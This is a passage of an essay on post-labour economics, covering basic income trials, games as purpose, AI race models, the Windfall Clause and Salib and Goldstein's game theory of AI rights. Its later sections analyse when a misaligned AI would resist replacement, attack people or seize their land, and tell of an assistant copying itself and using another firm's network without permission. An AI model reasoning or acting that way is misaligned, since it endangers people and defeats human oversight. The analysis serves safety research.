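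The study also doesn't show whether a game would have worked as well as a job. The surveys produced information that somebody wanted, and the workers may have cared about that more than about having a routine and people to talk to. Adding a fourth group that spent the same hours with the same people on a game of no use to anyone could have settled this.

### Surrounded by workers

The participants in Texas, Illinois and Finland lived among people with jobs, which could mislead us in two ways. Someone who stops working in Dallas has fewer people to spend the day with and may have to explain themselves to relatives. That pressure probably keeps some people in work who would otherwise leave, so many more might stop if their friends did too. It also makes not working less pleasant than it would be in a society where hardly anyone worked.

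Attitudes to work can be hard to change. Vivalt and colleagues cite a companion study in which people who received the $1,000 a month came to value work more than the comparison group did, and to think worse of people who didn't work. An observer in the Game Culture Civilization might face the same disapproval for not playing.

The participants also knew that the money would stop. In the last year of the US trial, recipients did more to look for a job. Someone with a payment for life and no jobs to go back to would have less reason to keep up their skills. The $12,000 a year was also half the $24,000 basic income in the earlier examples, and most recipients lived on wages as well.

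Small trials can't change the labour market either. If millions of people received enough money to turn down bad jobs, employers would have to raise wages or make the jobs more pleasant, as Korinek and Juelfs show in their model. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the jobs people held, but employers had no reason to change anything for 1,000 people scattered over 19 counties.

### Could games make a good life?

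In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that we should welcome the disappearance of those jobs. Many employees might agree. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2022 Gallup survey in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, were not engaged in their work. They infer that many of these people would be better off without a job even if they received less than their old wage.

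Danaher is more worried about what machines would do outside work. If AI also does the science and solves the social problems, people lose the chance to achieve anything important. We could try to keep up by merging with technology, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other low-stakes activities. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as choosing to overcome obstacles you could have avoided. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but getting it there would then be no achievement.

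Chess supports Danaher's view. Computers have been better than the world champion since the late 1990s, and millions of people still play, study and admire human champions. They value the difficulty and the skill, neither of which depends on being the best player.

The main objection is that some achievements matter because of their results. A researcher who cures a disease has done something difficult, but the patients care about the cure. If the cure already existed and the researcher rediscovered it as a puzzle, most people would think something was missing. Danaher accepts that people would give up achievements of this kind but argues that what remains is enough for a good life, though someone whose proudest moment was saving a patient might reasonably disagree.

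In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs but fill their time with hobbies, from deep redundancy, in which the hobbies lose their purpose too. You might go to the gym to stay fit, but a pill could do that for you. You might enjoy raising your children, but a robot could be a better parent. You could still do these things yourself, but you would not need to.

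He thinks a good life is still possible. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals. They could also keep up relationships and traditions that require them to take part in person, such as attending a friend's wedding, where a robot couldn't take their place however well it behaved.

On this account, pure games could give people a purpose that isn't artificial, because people would need human doctors if the AI failed. That purpose would shrink as AI became more reliable, though. Once failure was almost unthinkable, practising surgery by hand would be closer to historical re-enactment and would have to attract people for the same reasons.

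Danaher and Bostrom mostly ask whether a life without work can be good, rather than whether most people would find such a life for themselves. Korinek and Juelfs think society would have to help people find it. They suggest that, just as retired people have a respectable story about why they aren't working, we could tell a similar story about everyone, in which humanity has finished its economic task and can retire. They add that it might take a new generation to believe this, since parents have long taught their children that hard work is a virtue.

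### Who would keep up the dull skills?

In a status economy, plenty of people should still want to play football, but it is much harder to see who would practise restarting a sewage plant by hand, year after year, for an emergency that might never come.

Skills fade quickly when a machine does part of the job. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too. Still, these were experienced doctors who did the procedure regularly, and in a post-labour society they might hardly do it at all.

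Institutions that can give orders can keep an old skill alive. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, but restored the requirement in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Game Culture Civilization can't order anyone to learn anything. Volunteers do sometimes take on vital work, and they make up around two-thirds of firefighters in the United States. But people admire firefighters, and the work is at least sometimes exciting.

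Korinek and Juelfs offer a way to decide when society should pay for an activity that the market doesn't reward. In general they think people should work only if they produce enough or enjoy the work enough. Someone who prefers an hour of work to an hour of leisure should keep working even if the work is worth nothing to anyone else, and they need no subsidy to do so. The refugees who were willing to work for free fit this description, though they had few better uses for their time.

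A subsidy makes sense when people ignore some of the benefits of what they do. They may ignore benefits to others, such as friendships at work or political stability. They may also misjudge what is good for them, like someone who turns down a job and drifts through lonely days but would have been happier with a routine. In terms of money, the formula that Korinek and Juelfs derive is

Subsidy per hour = benefit to others + (real benefit to the person − benefit the person expects)

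If the result is negative, the government should tax the activity instead. The figures in the table are invented, apart from the arithmetic.

| Activity | Benefit to others | Real benefit to the person | Benefit the person expects | Subsidy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a neighbourhood café | $3 | $8 | $5 | $6 |
| Climbing a famous ranking | −$4 | $6 | $9 | −$7 |
| Practising to run the water supply without AI | $200 | $2 | $2 | $200 |

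The $200 figure is based on a city with a 1% chance each year of an AI failure that would do $1 billion of damage unless trained people took over the water supply. A crew that could prevent the damage would save the city an average of $10 million a year. If 500 people each practised for 100 hours a year, that would be $200 per hour of practice, although on almost every day the practice would achieve nothing visible.

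People gain status for what others can see, so a status economy would tend to reward players in the famous ranking more than the water crew, even though the ranking would attract plenty of players without any help and the crew would be short of people. Under Beyond Singularity, officials could award the crew extra points, but audiences might not respect points handed out to fill vacancies.

Paying the crew would be simpler. At $50 an hour, it would cost $2.5 million a year, far less than the damage it prevents. Even if a city of a million people needed a hundred such crews for different emergencies, only 5% of the population would serve, for about two hours a week, at a cost of $250 per resident a year. A post-labour society could easily afford that, but it would still depend on some paid work.

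Surgery would be harder to preserve than plumbing. Surgeons need far more than two hours' practice a week, and they can learn only part of the skill on simulators. They must eventually operate on real patients, who would have to accept a human surgeon when a machine would be safer. Patients might agree to this for minor operations, perhaps in return for money, but few would agree to it for heart surgery.

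Korinek and Juelfs are wary of making benefits depend on work, because people disagree about what work is good for and those who value it could impose their choice on everyone else. They would support jobs during the transition for people who want them, but expect that in the long run society will find better ways to provide friendship, routine and purpose. That seems plausible, since clubs, churches and sports teams already provide all three. Emergency skills are different, because although a simpler machine could cover for some failures, a city would need people who had kept practising to handle the rest.

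## Would a post-labour society slow the race to build AI?

Even a society that gave everyone an income and a purpose would be in danger if developers released a misaligned AI system in their hurry to beat one another. Some writers think a post-labour society would also remove or weaken the reason to hurry. The strong form of their argument is that companies race for profit, so a society that stopped pursuing profit would have no race. The weak form is that people would still want to win, but if winners had to share the proceeds, developers would have less to lose by being beaten and would take fewer risks to win.

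### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

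Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while its rival has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.4. Their scores are −0.2 and 0.1, so the less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost could have high enmity towards a competitor it admires.

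Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is, only that both capabilities lie between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. If they choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε changes its prospects in two ways:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/µ.
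- Half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the team loses ε/2.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

s = µ / (2e)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. A small µ means that cutting corners matters more than skill, and teams then choose less safety. The table uses µ = 1. Its last column gives the risk when both teams know exactly how capable each of them is. The stronger team then wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, which is just low enough to stop the weaker team from trying to overtake it.

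| Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster | Risk if both teams know who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 23% |

Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger entirely if the teams have no information about capabilities, but otherwise reduces it only from 67% to 42%. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were closer to the first case, because nobody knew how hard building AI would be. Companies now compare their models on public tests as soon as they release them, so the last column may be more realistic.

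The number of teams matters as much as enmity does. With n teams that don't know their capabilities, the formula becomes s = µ/(ne), so five teams with an enmity of 0.5 would choose 40% safety. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure e or µ for a real company. But the model does show that, to slow the race, a post-labour society would have to change how much worse losing seems than winning to the people who decide how fast to go.

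### Would ending profit end the race?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the arms race between AI companies to their pursuit of profit, data and market dominance. It proposes turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or having governments take over AI development, perhaps through an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It favours guaranteed jobs over a basic income, so people would still work in the economy it describes, but its argument about profit would apply equally to a post-labour society.

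The Game Culture Civilization would replace profit with status, in the hope that people who compete in games have less reason to build an unsafe superintelligence.

Profit is a large part of the motive today. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in a January 2026 essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Whether removing the money would stop the race depends on what else teams want from winning.

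In the model, enmity is the share of a safe victory's value that a team loses if a rival wins instead. The invented numbers below break that value down for a race between two companies and one between two governments. Both races start with an enmity of 0.8.

| | Two companies | Two governments |
|---|---|---|
| Value if a rival wins safely | 20 | 20 |
| Extra value of the profit from winning | 60 | 10 |
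| Extra value of power, security and prestige | 20 | 70 |
| Safety chosen | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Enmity without profit | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Safety chosen without profit | 100% | 64% |

Without profit, the companies choose full safety, but the governments hardly change their choices. The strong argument could therefore be right about companies, and a race could still happen.

History supports the distinction. American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, although some of them had once worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. Germany, the rival they had feared, had surrendered two months earlier. Profit played little part. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it competed with the United States in nuclear weapons and ran a secret biological weapons programme, from which anthrax escaped in 1979 and killed dozens of people. Supporters of a post-growth economy could answer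 that the Soviet Union was obsessed with growth and military power. That is true, but it means that abolishing private profit isn't enough to prevent such races.

Non-profit laboratories can race too. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, and its founders wanted to be at the forefront of AI before there was much profit in it. Four years later it added a for-profit arm because it needed more money for computing. Post-growth economists could reasonably take this change as evidence for their view, since a non-profit that has to compete with for-profit companies comes under pressure to become for-profit itself.

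Competition for status could intensify the race. Investors can own shares in several AI companies and profit whichever wins, but only one team can be first, and in a society organised around recognition, building the first superintelligence might bring more of it than anything else. In the early 1950s, scientists raced to find the structure of DNA mainly for the credit. The Game Culture Civilization would also give high status to people who find dangerous faults in AI systems, but to offset the incentive to be first, it would have to honour people for delaying a launch at least as much as for launching.

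Some post-growth proposals could slow the race without changing anyone's motives. Suppose six companies, three in each of two countries, have an enmity of 0.5 and don't know their capabilities. They would choose 33% safety. If each country merged its companies into one national project, the two projects would choose full safety at the same enmity, or 50% safety if national rivalry raised enmity to 1. Caps on the energy or computing power that AI developers may use would slow them directly. A government could introduce either measure while everyone still had a job.

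### Sharing the winnings

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-developed plan for sharing the proceeds. Its main aim is to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Under the clause, AI companies would promise now to donate part of any enormous profits they make later. The rates would rise in steps, like income tax, as a company's yearly profit grew as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

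| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is roughly $120 trillion today, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would donate about $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit.

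Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race model. Let τ be the share of its winnings that the winner gives away, and let d measure how little the teams value the donations. If d is 0, a team values a donated dollar as much as a dollar of its own, and if d is 1, the donations are worthless to it. The clause changes enmity to

new enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

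The table applies this to two teams that start with an enmity of 1 and don't know their capabilities. Without the clause they would choose 50% safety.

| Share given away | Safety if d = 0 | Safety if d = 0.4 | Safety if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 53% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 65% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The company in the 2060 example gives away about 10%, which would barely slow the race. To have much effect on safety, the clause would need far higher rates, and the money would have to go to something the losers care about.

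Higher rates needn't deter companies. On the model's scale, each team can expect 0.25 points without the clause, because it wins half the time and half of those victories end in disaster. If d is 0.4 and the winner gives away 65%, each team can expect about 0.57 points, because the risk of disaster is gone and the loser also gets something. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. But the researchers assume that a disaster would hurt all companies equally, and that nobody can make enormous profits without risking disaster.

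They also assume that every competitor joins. If only some do, the others can offer investors a better return. The longer report on the clause discusses this problem under the heading “The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms”. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only after everyone has signed. This protects the companies that sign first, but lets any single company block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

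The promise was also much easier to make in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the expected cost for a company with a 1% chance of success was about $650 million in 2010 dollars, after discounting future payments, or roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. With a 50% chance of success, the same calculation gives $32 billion, so a company that thinks it is close to winning has the most to lose by signing.

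### Who controls the money?

A forum essay, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause might intensify the race its supporters want to ease. Without the clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of its profits as they like. If the company has to donate half its profits, they keep 5% and may also decide which causes get the donated half. An executive with strong political views might prefer that, and might be even more anxious to stop a rival with opposite views from winning.

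A reader of the essay objected that the original plan would pay the money into a trust outside the company's control. The author replied that, as far as they knew, no company had set up such a binding trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of say in designing one.

In the model, the winner would value the donations because it controlled them, but the loser would see them as a rival's political fund, so they would not make losing any less bad. The essay suggests that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone in the world in equal shares. A public wealth fund that pays every citizen the same dividend would solve this problem better than a voluntary donation, since no chief executive could direct the money.

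A dividend might still have little effect on the people leading the race. Suppose a founder would have $200 billion after winning, and a new tax cuts this to $100 billion to fund a dividend of $1,000 a year for everyone. The $1,000 would make no difference to the founder, and $200 billion can probably buy little that $100 billion can't. The tax would discourage investors more, because they compare the return with what they could earn elsewhere.

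Many investors already have little stake in which company wins. A pension fund that owns shares in every large technology company, for example, shares in the gains whichever comes first. A public fund that owned half of each leading AI company would be in the same position, and it could use its votes to make them all slow down, although it might prefer them all to grow faster. Shared ownership therefore helps most if the owners can overrule the people who want to win.

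### When safer technology doesn't reduce the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states for a military or political advantage. In each round, a state can use a new technology at once or wait until it understands the risks better. In this model, safety research can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller.

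Suppose a state chooses a cautious version of an AI weapon, with a 5% chance of disaster, over a more powerful version with a 25% chance. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%. The state finds this acceptable and switches, which triples the chance of disaster. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 3%, switching would have made everyone safer.

In the draft of their paper, Stafford and colleagues find that the effect of safety research depends on the enmity between states. When enmity is high, states often use their most powerful technology despite the danger, so making it safer helps, but when enmity is lower, they are more likely to be holding back, and a small safety improvement can tempt them to use it. Lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster in the model, but safety research has to achieve more before it is useful. A post-labour society that rewarded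 people for finding and fixing faults would need to ensure that no minor repair became an excuse to launch.

In the model, falling behind is dangerous when a state is very hostile to the leader and only a little behind. Such a state cuts corners on safety because taking that risk is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can be more careful. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. To illustrate the effect of hostility, Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take such a risk to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might.

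A basic income in either country would not change this. Russia would be no less afraid of an American weapon if every American received $24,000 a year, and might be more afraid if the payments came from an AI industry that also supplied the American army. The money would have to cross borders to make losing less harmful for a rival government. O'Keefe and colleagues count such cross-border payments as an advantage of the Windfall Clause over national taxes. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one dangerous technology.

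### What if one country slows down alone?

A common objection to slowing down is that less careful countries would take the lead. A rough test in the race model starts with two countries that have an enmity of 1 and each choose 50% safety. One of them then becomes a post-labour society and insists on full safety.

If its rival carries on as before, the careful country wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls slightly, from 50% to 44%. But the rival now has less to fear and can be more careful too. Its best choice is about 82% safety, at which it still wins two races in three, and the risk falls to 12%. If the careful country left the race, its rival would have no reason to hurry and could choose full safety.

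In the model, one country's restraint makes the world safer, even though that country will probably lose. Choosing full safety can benefit even a country with an enmity of 1, provided that its rival also becomes more careful. Such a country can expect 0.25 points when both choose 50% safety, and 0.33 when it chooses full safety and its rival chooses 82%. If it chooses full safety and its rival stays at 50%, it can expect only 0.125. Leaving the race would give it nothing, so leaving makes sense only for a country that expects life under its rival's lead to be tolerable.

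The result is less encouraging with more than two countries. When one of five teams drops out, the other four raise their safety only from 20% to 25%. The model also assumes that every team could build a safe AI if it took the time. If the country that leaves is the only one that knows how, its departure could make a disaster more likely.

### Rules that work sooner

A post-labour society might also arrive too late to slow the race. It can't fully exist until machines do most of the work, and by then somebody will have built the AI that everyone was racing to build. It could still slow a later race, from AI that matches people to AI far more capable than them, but only if the two were years apart.

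The weak argument has an advantage here, because a law that taxes future winnings can change what companies expect to gain as soon as it passes. But Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's own proposals would restrict what racing companies may do, whatever they hope to gain. Independent experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei also supports a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, but to provide for them rather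 than to slow the race.

In the race model, such a law sets a minimum for s. If every team had to choose at least 90% safety, the risk of disaster couldn't exceed 10%, however badly the teams wanted to win. Real regulators can't observe s and would have to rely on tests that might miss problems. A rule about releases also leaves companies free to race until release, and a dangerous system could cause harm inside the laboratory. An American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer.

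Still, a company that makes money from AI has asked for rules that could stop it from selling its own products. The race model helps explain why, since a company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to slow down alone. The company may also have a commercial interest in the rules, because large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones.

Governments seem to respond more to threats. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, exposed serious risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. He welcomes an executive order from the Trump administration as a modest step towards more government involvement in AI. Fear for national security can lead a government to test a dangerous model before release, but it can also make the government want such a model before its rivals have one.

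## Would AI systems have reason to respect the arrangement?

Tests can miss a dangerous model, and a developer in a hurry may skip them. A misaligned AI system could therefore end up running much of the economy in a post-labour society. People would live on what it produced, and their safety would depend on whether it gained more by leaving them alone or by taking everything.

The form of society makes little difference to an AI system that shares human aims, because it would treat people well under almost any arrangement. (If it shares only its owner's aims, the danger comes from the owner.) It also makes little difference to a misaligned system that neither needs nor fears people, because it could take their land and energy without losing anything. Laws and customs matter mainly for a misaligned system that still needs or fears people, either because they can do some things with fewer resources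 than it can or because it would lose a lot by fighting them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) focus on systems that still depend on people. They call these systems moderately powerful, meaning that their abilities are very roughly human. People can switch off anything weaker, and no law would restrain anything much stronger. Salib and Goldstein propose letting moderately powerful systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as corporations already can. The argument requires only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

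### Why each side might strike first

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that built it. Suppose its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The company would profit from replacing it, but the old system could then no longer pursue its goals, so it would have a reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the company, which would give the system a reason to disable them too.

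Salib and Goldstein reduce the options for humans and AI systems to attacking the other side or ignoring it. Attacking means permanently disabling the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

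If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do people, although if both attack, each gets a third of what it would have had in peace.

The payoff numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters, and that order is based on the assumption that striking first is a big advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the relationship might instead resemble a game of chicken, in which war is so destructive that each side would rather give way than fight. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the hardest to escape.

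Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Protecting it from deletion might help. If companies can't delete an AI but can still make it work for them, the payoffs in the model are 3,500 for people and 1,500 for an obedient AI, which is more than the 1,000 the AI would get from a war.

However, this solution is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AI from attacking. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so no deal is possible. The protection also requires people to give something up, so an AI might doubt that they would honour it for long. And if the AI was getting stronger every year, people would be tempted to attack while they could still win.

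### How trade could keep the peace

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the other side gets nothing, so neither would risk trading. If the victim can sue, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word. AI systems would also need property rights, because otherwise their owners could confiscate whatever they earned.

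An attack worth 5,000 gains far more than a single trade worth 3, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than an attack would have gained, even against someone who doesn't fight back.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But adding more trades isn't always enough. If an AI discounts the future at 5% a year, daily trades are worth about 22,000 in total, but weekly trades are worth only about 3,200, however long they continue, so the AI would do better to attack. The risk of replacement has a similar effect. If the AI trades daily but has a 30% chance each year of being replaced and losing everything, its expected total is only about 3,100. Trade therefore has to be frequent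 or valuable, and an AI's rights have to be secure.

Each side also has to trust the other, because someone who keeps the peace while the other side attacks still ends up with nothing. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is the better choice if

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

| Number of trades each side expects | Value of peace | Trust needed to keep the peace |
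|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,333 | about 10,000 | 17% |
| 6,667 | about 20,000 | 6% |

Peace is possible but extremely fragile at 1,667 trades, and it can survive a lot of suspicion at 6,667. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights before the systems become dangerous, partly to build trust. People could force weak systems to work for nothing, so giving up that free labour to trade with them would be a sign of good intentions.

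There is some evidence that trade prevents violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 even though they were important trading partners. All these people also had something to offer one another, which may not be true of people and advanced AI.

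### What if people have nothing to sell?

A post-labour society takes away the main thing people could trade with AI systems, their labour. Salib and Goldstein themselves write that if people had nothing to offer, an AI would do best to seize their resources at once.

The peace could break down even before human work lost its value. In the model, it holds only if neither side knows when trading will end. Suppose both know there will be exactly 10,000 trades. At the last one, each side gets 3 by trading and 5,000 by attacking while the other trades, so both attack. At the second-to-last, each expects an attack next time, so it attacks first. The same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, so both sides attack at the start. Nobody can know exactly when human work will become worthless, but a society that plans for that day tells its trading partners that the day is coming.

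Salib and Goldstein answer that the day might never come, because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computing power, it might pay people to look after its servers, even though it could do the job better itself, and use the computing power this saves to find more primes. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

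Even if the AI is short of computing power, the gains from trade would shrink along with human wages as computing got cheaper, and could become far too small to outweigh the benefits of an attack.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that, to make trade last, people learn skills that complement AI, and that the law might stop AI systems from improving at particular tasks that people still do better. A post-labour society would tend to work against this by giving people less reason to learn skills that anyone would pay for. The pure games in the Game Culture Civilization would preserve some skills, but these help people manage without AI rather than be useful to it.

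### Land, courts and goodwill

People might offer something other than work. Suppose an AI pays them 100 a year for something worth 150 a year to it, so it gains 50 a year by trading peacefully. The table uses invented numbers to compare this with what the AI would gain by attacking, before subtracting the cost of fighting.

| What people supply | Yearly gain from trade | Yearly gain after an attack |
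|---|---|---|
| Work | 50 | 0, if the workers die or refuse to work |
| Land | 50 | 150 |
| Factories and data centres, half of which survive | 50 | 75 |

People's work protects them because an attacker who killed them would lose it. Land remains after its owners die, so an AI would keep paying rent only if fighting cost it more than 100 a year. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone can keep the peace only until the resources have changed hands. If people rented out their land instead of selling it, they would receive payments for longer, but the AI would have the same reason to seize it.

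A legal order shared with people might give AI systems a stronger reason to respect the arrangement. If there are many systems with different goals, they may need courts and property rights to deal with one another. Taking everything from people would then set a precedent that could be used against any of the systems.

The precedent might not be enough to stop them. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish origin. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, because their trading partners might suddenly be imprisoned while still owing them money. The confiscations damaged trade but continued anyway. A single AI system, or many copies with the same goals, would need neutral courts even less.

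People might also rely on the goodwill of AI systems, but goodwill is a form of alignment. A change in society won't create it in a system that lacks it, and people don't need to bargain for their lives with a system that already has it. Goodwill could be cheap. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, paying $24,000 a year to each of eight billion people would take less than 0.2% of it. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain tasks, as we prefer human actors and athletes.

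### Making an attack expensive

People who have nothing to sell can still inflict losses in a war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect an average of 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

By the same calculation, a stronger AI would let people keep less. An AI with a 95% chance of winning a war can expect to gain 76% of all resources from it, so it would accept a peace in which people keep up to 24%. If its weapons are also so precise that a war would destroy only 1% of resources, it can expect 94%, and people can keep at most 6%. The basic income of $24,000 in the earlier example took about 13% of output. If shares of output and resources are roughly comparable, an AI would accept that payment in the first case and attack in the second.

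People could deliberately increase the damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI attack. They expect this to hurt AI much more than people, because most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips.

In a post-labour society, however, advanced chips might run the farms and hospitals, so an AI might doubt that people would carry out a threat to destroy the chips. Pure games could make the threat more believable, since people who had practised running a water supply by hand would be more likely to survive without AI. The games could help keep the peace even if nobody ever needed the skills in an emergency.

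### Would owning the capital protect people?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge considers a future in which people own the AI economy and live well on its profits while contributing almost nothing. He thinks this is possible and perhaps close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't expect it to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at the start.

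People could lose their position without anyone breaking a law. Suppose they own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%. Capital earns 10% a year, people spend half of that income, and AI systems reinvest all of theirs. After about 99 years, AI systems would own as much as people. If capital earned 30% a year, this would take less than 40 years. People would be far richer than at the start, but they would no longer control most of the economy, and their property would depend on courts and police that AI systems might be running.

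*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about income, arguing that some people would still earn a lot from capital after wages disappeared. But it predicts that only a small fraction of people would own such capital. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* says that 7% of US tax returns report rental income, and that most of those filers couldn't live on the rent. A public wealth fund would give everyone a share, but it would be as vulnerable as any other owner if AI systems stopped respecting ownership.

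Another commenter on the essay agrees that people would probably lose power even in a peaceful transition, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Someone who cares about AI systems as well as people could reasonably take that view, though it would be little comfort to people who relied on the payments.

### Companies run by AI

If AI systems can own property, courts need to know which system owns what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. You ask an AI assistant to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, two FBI agents tell you that your network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the AI that approved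 the change.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Every official action would require a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the A-corp and its human owners.

The AI managers would have reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal the A-corp's money and computing time. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, so the law could deter them with fines.

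A-corps might suit a post-labour society because their human owners could include a public wealth fund, and their profits could pay for a basic income. But the owners' powers would be difficult to set. If owners could withdraw all of an A-corp's assets whenever they liked, its AI managers would have little more to lose than AI systems have today. If they couldn't, people would have less control than owners usually have. Competition might also favour A-corps that reinvested their profits over those that paid generous dividends.

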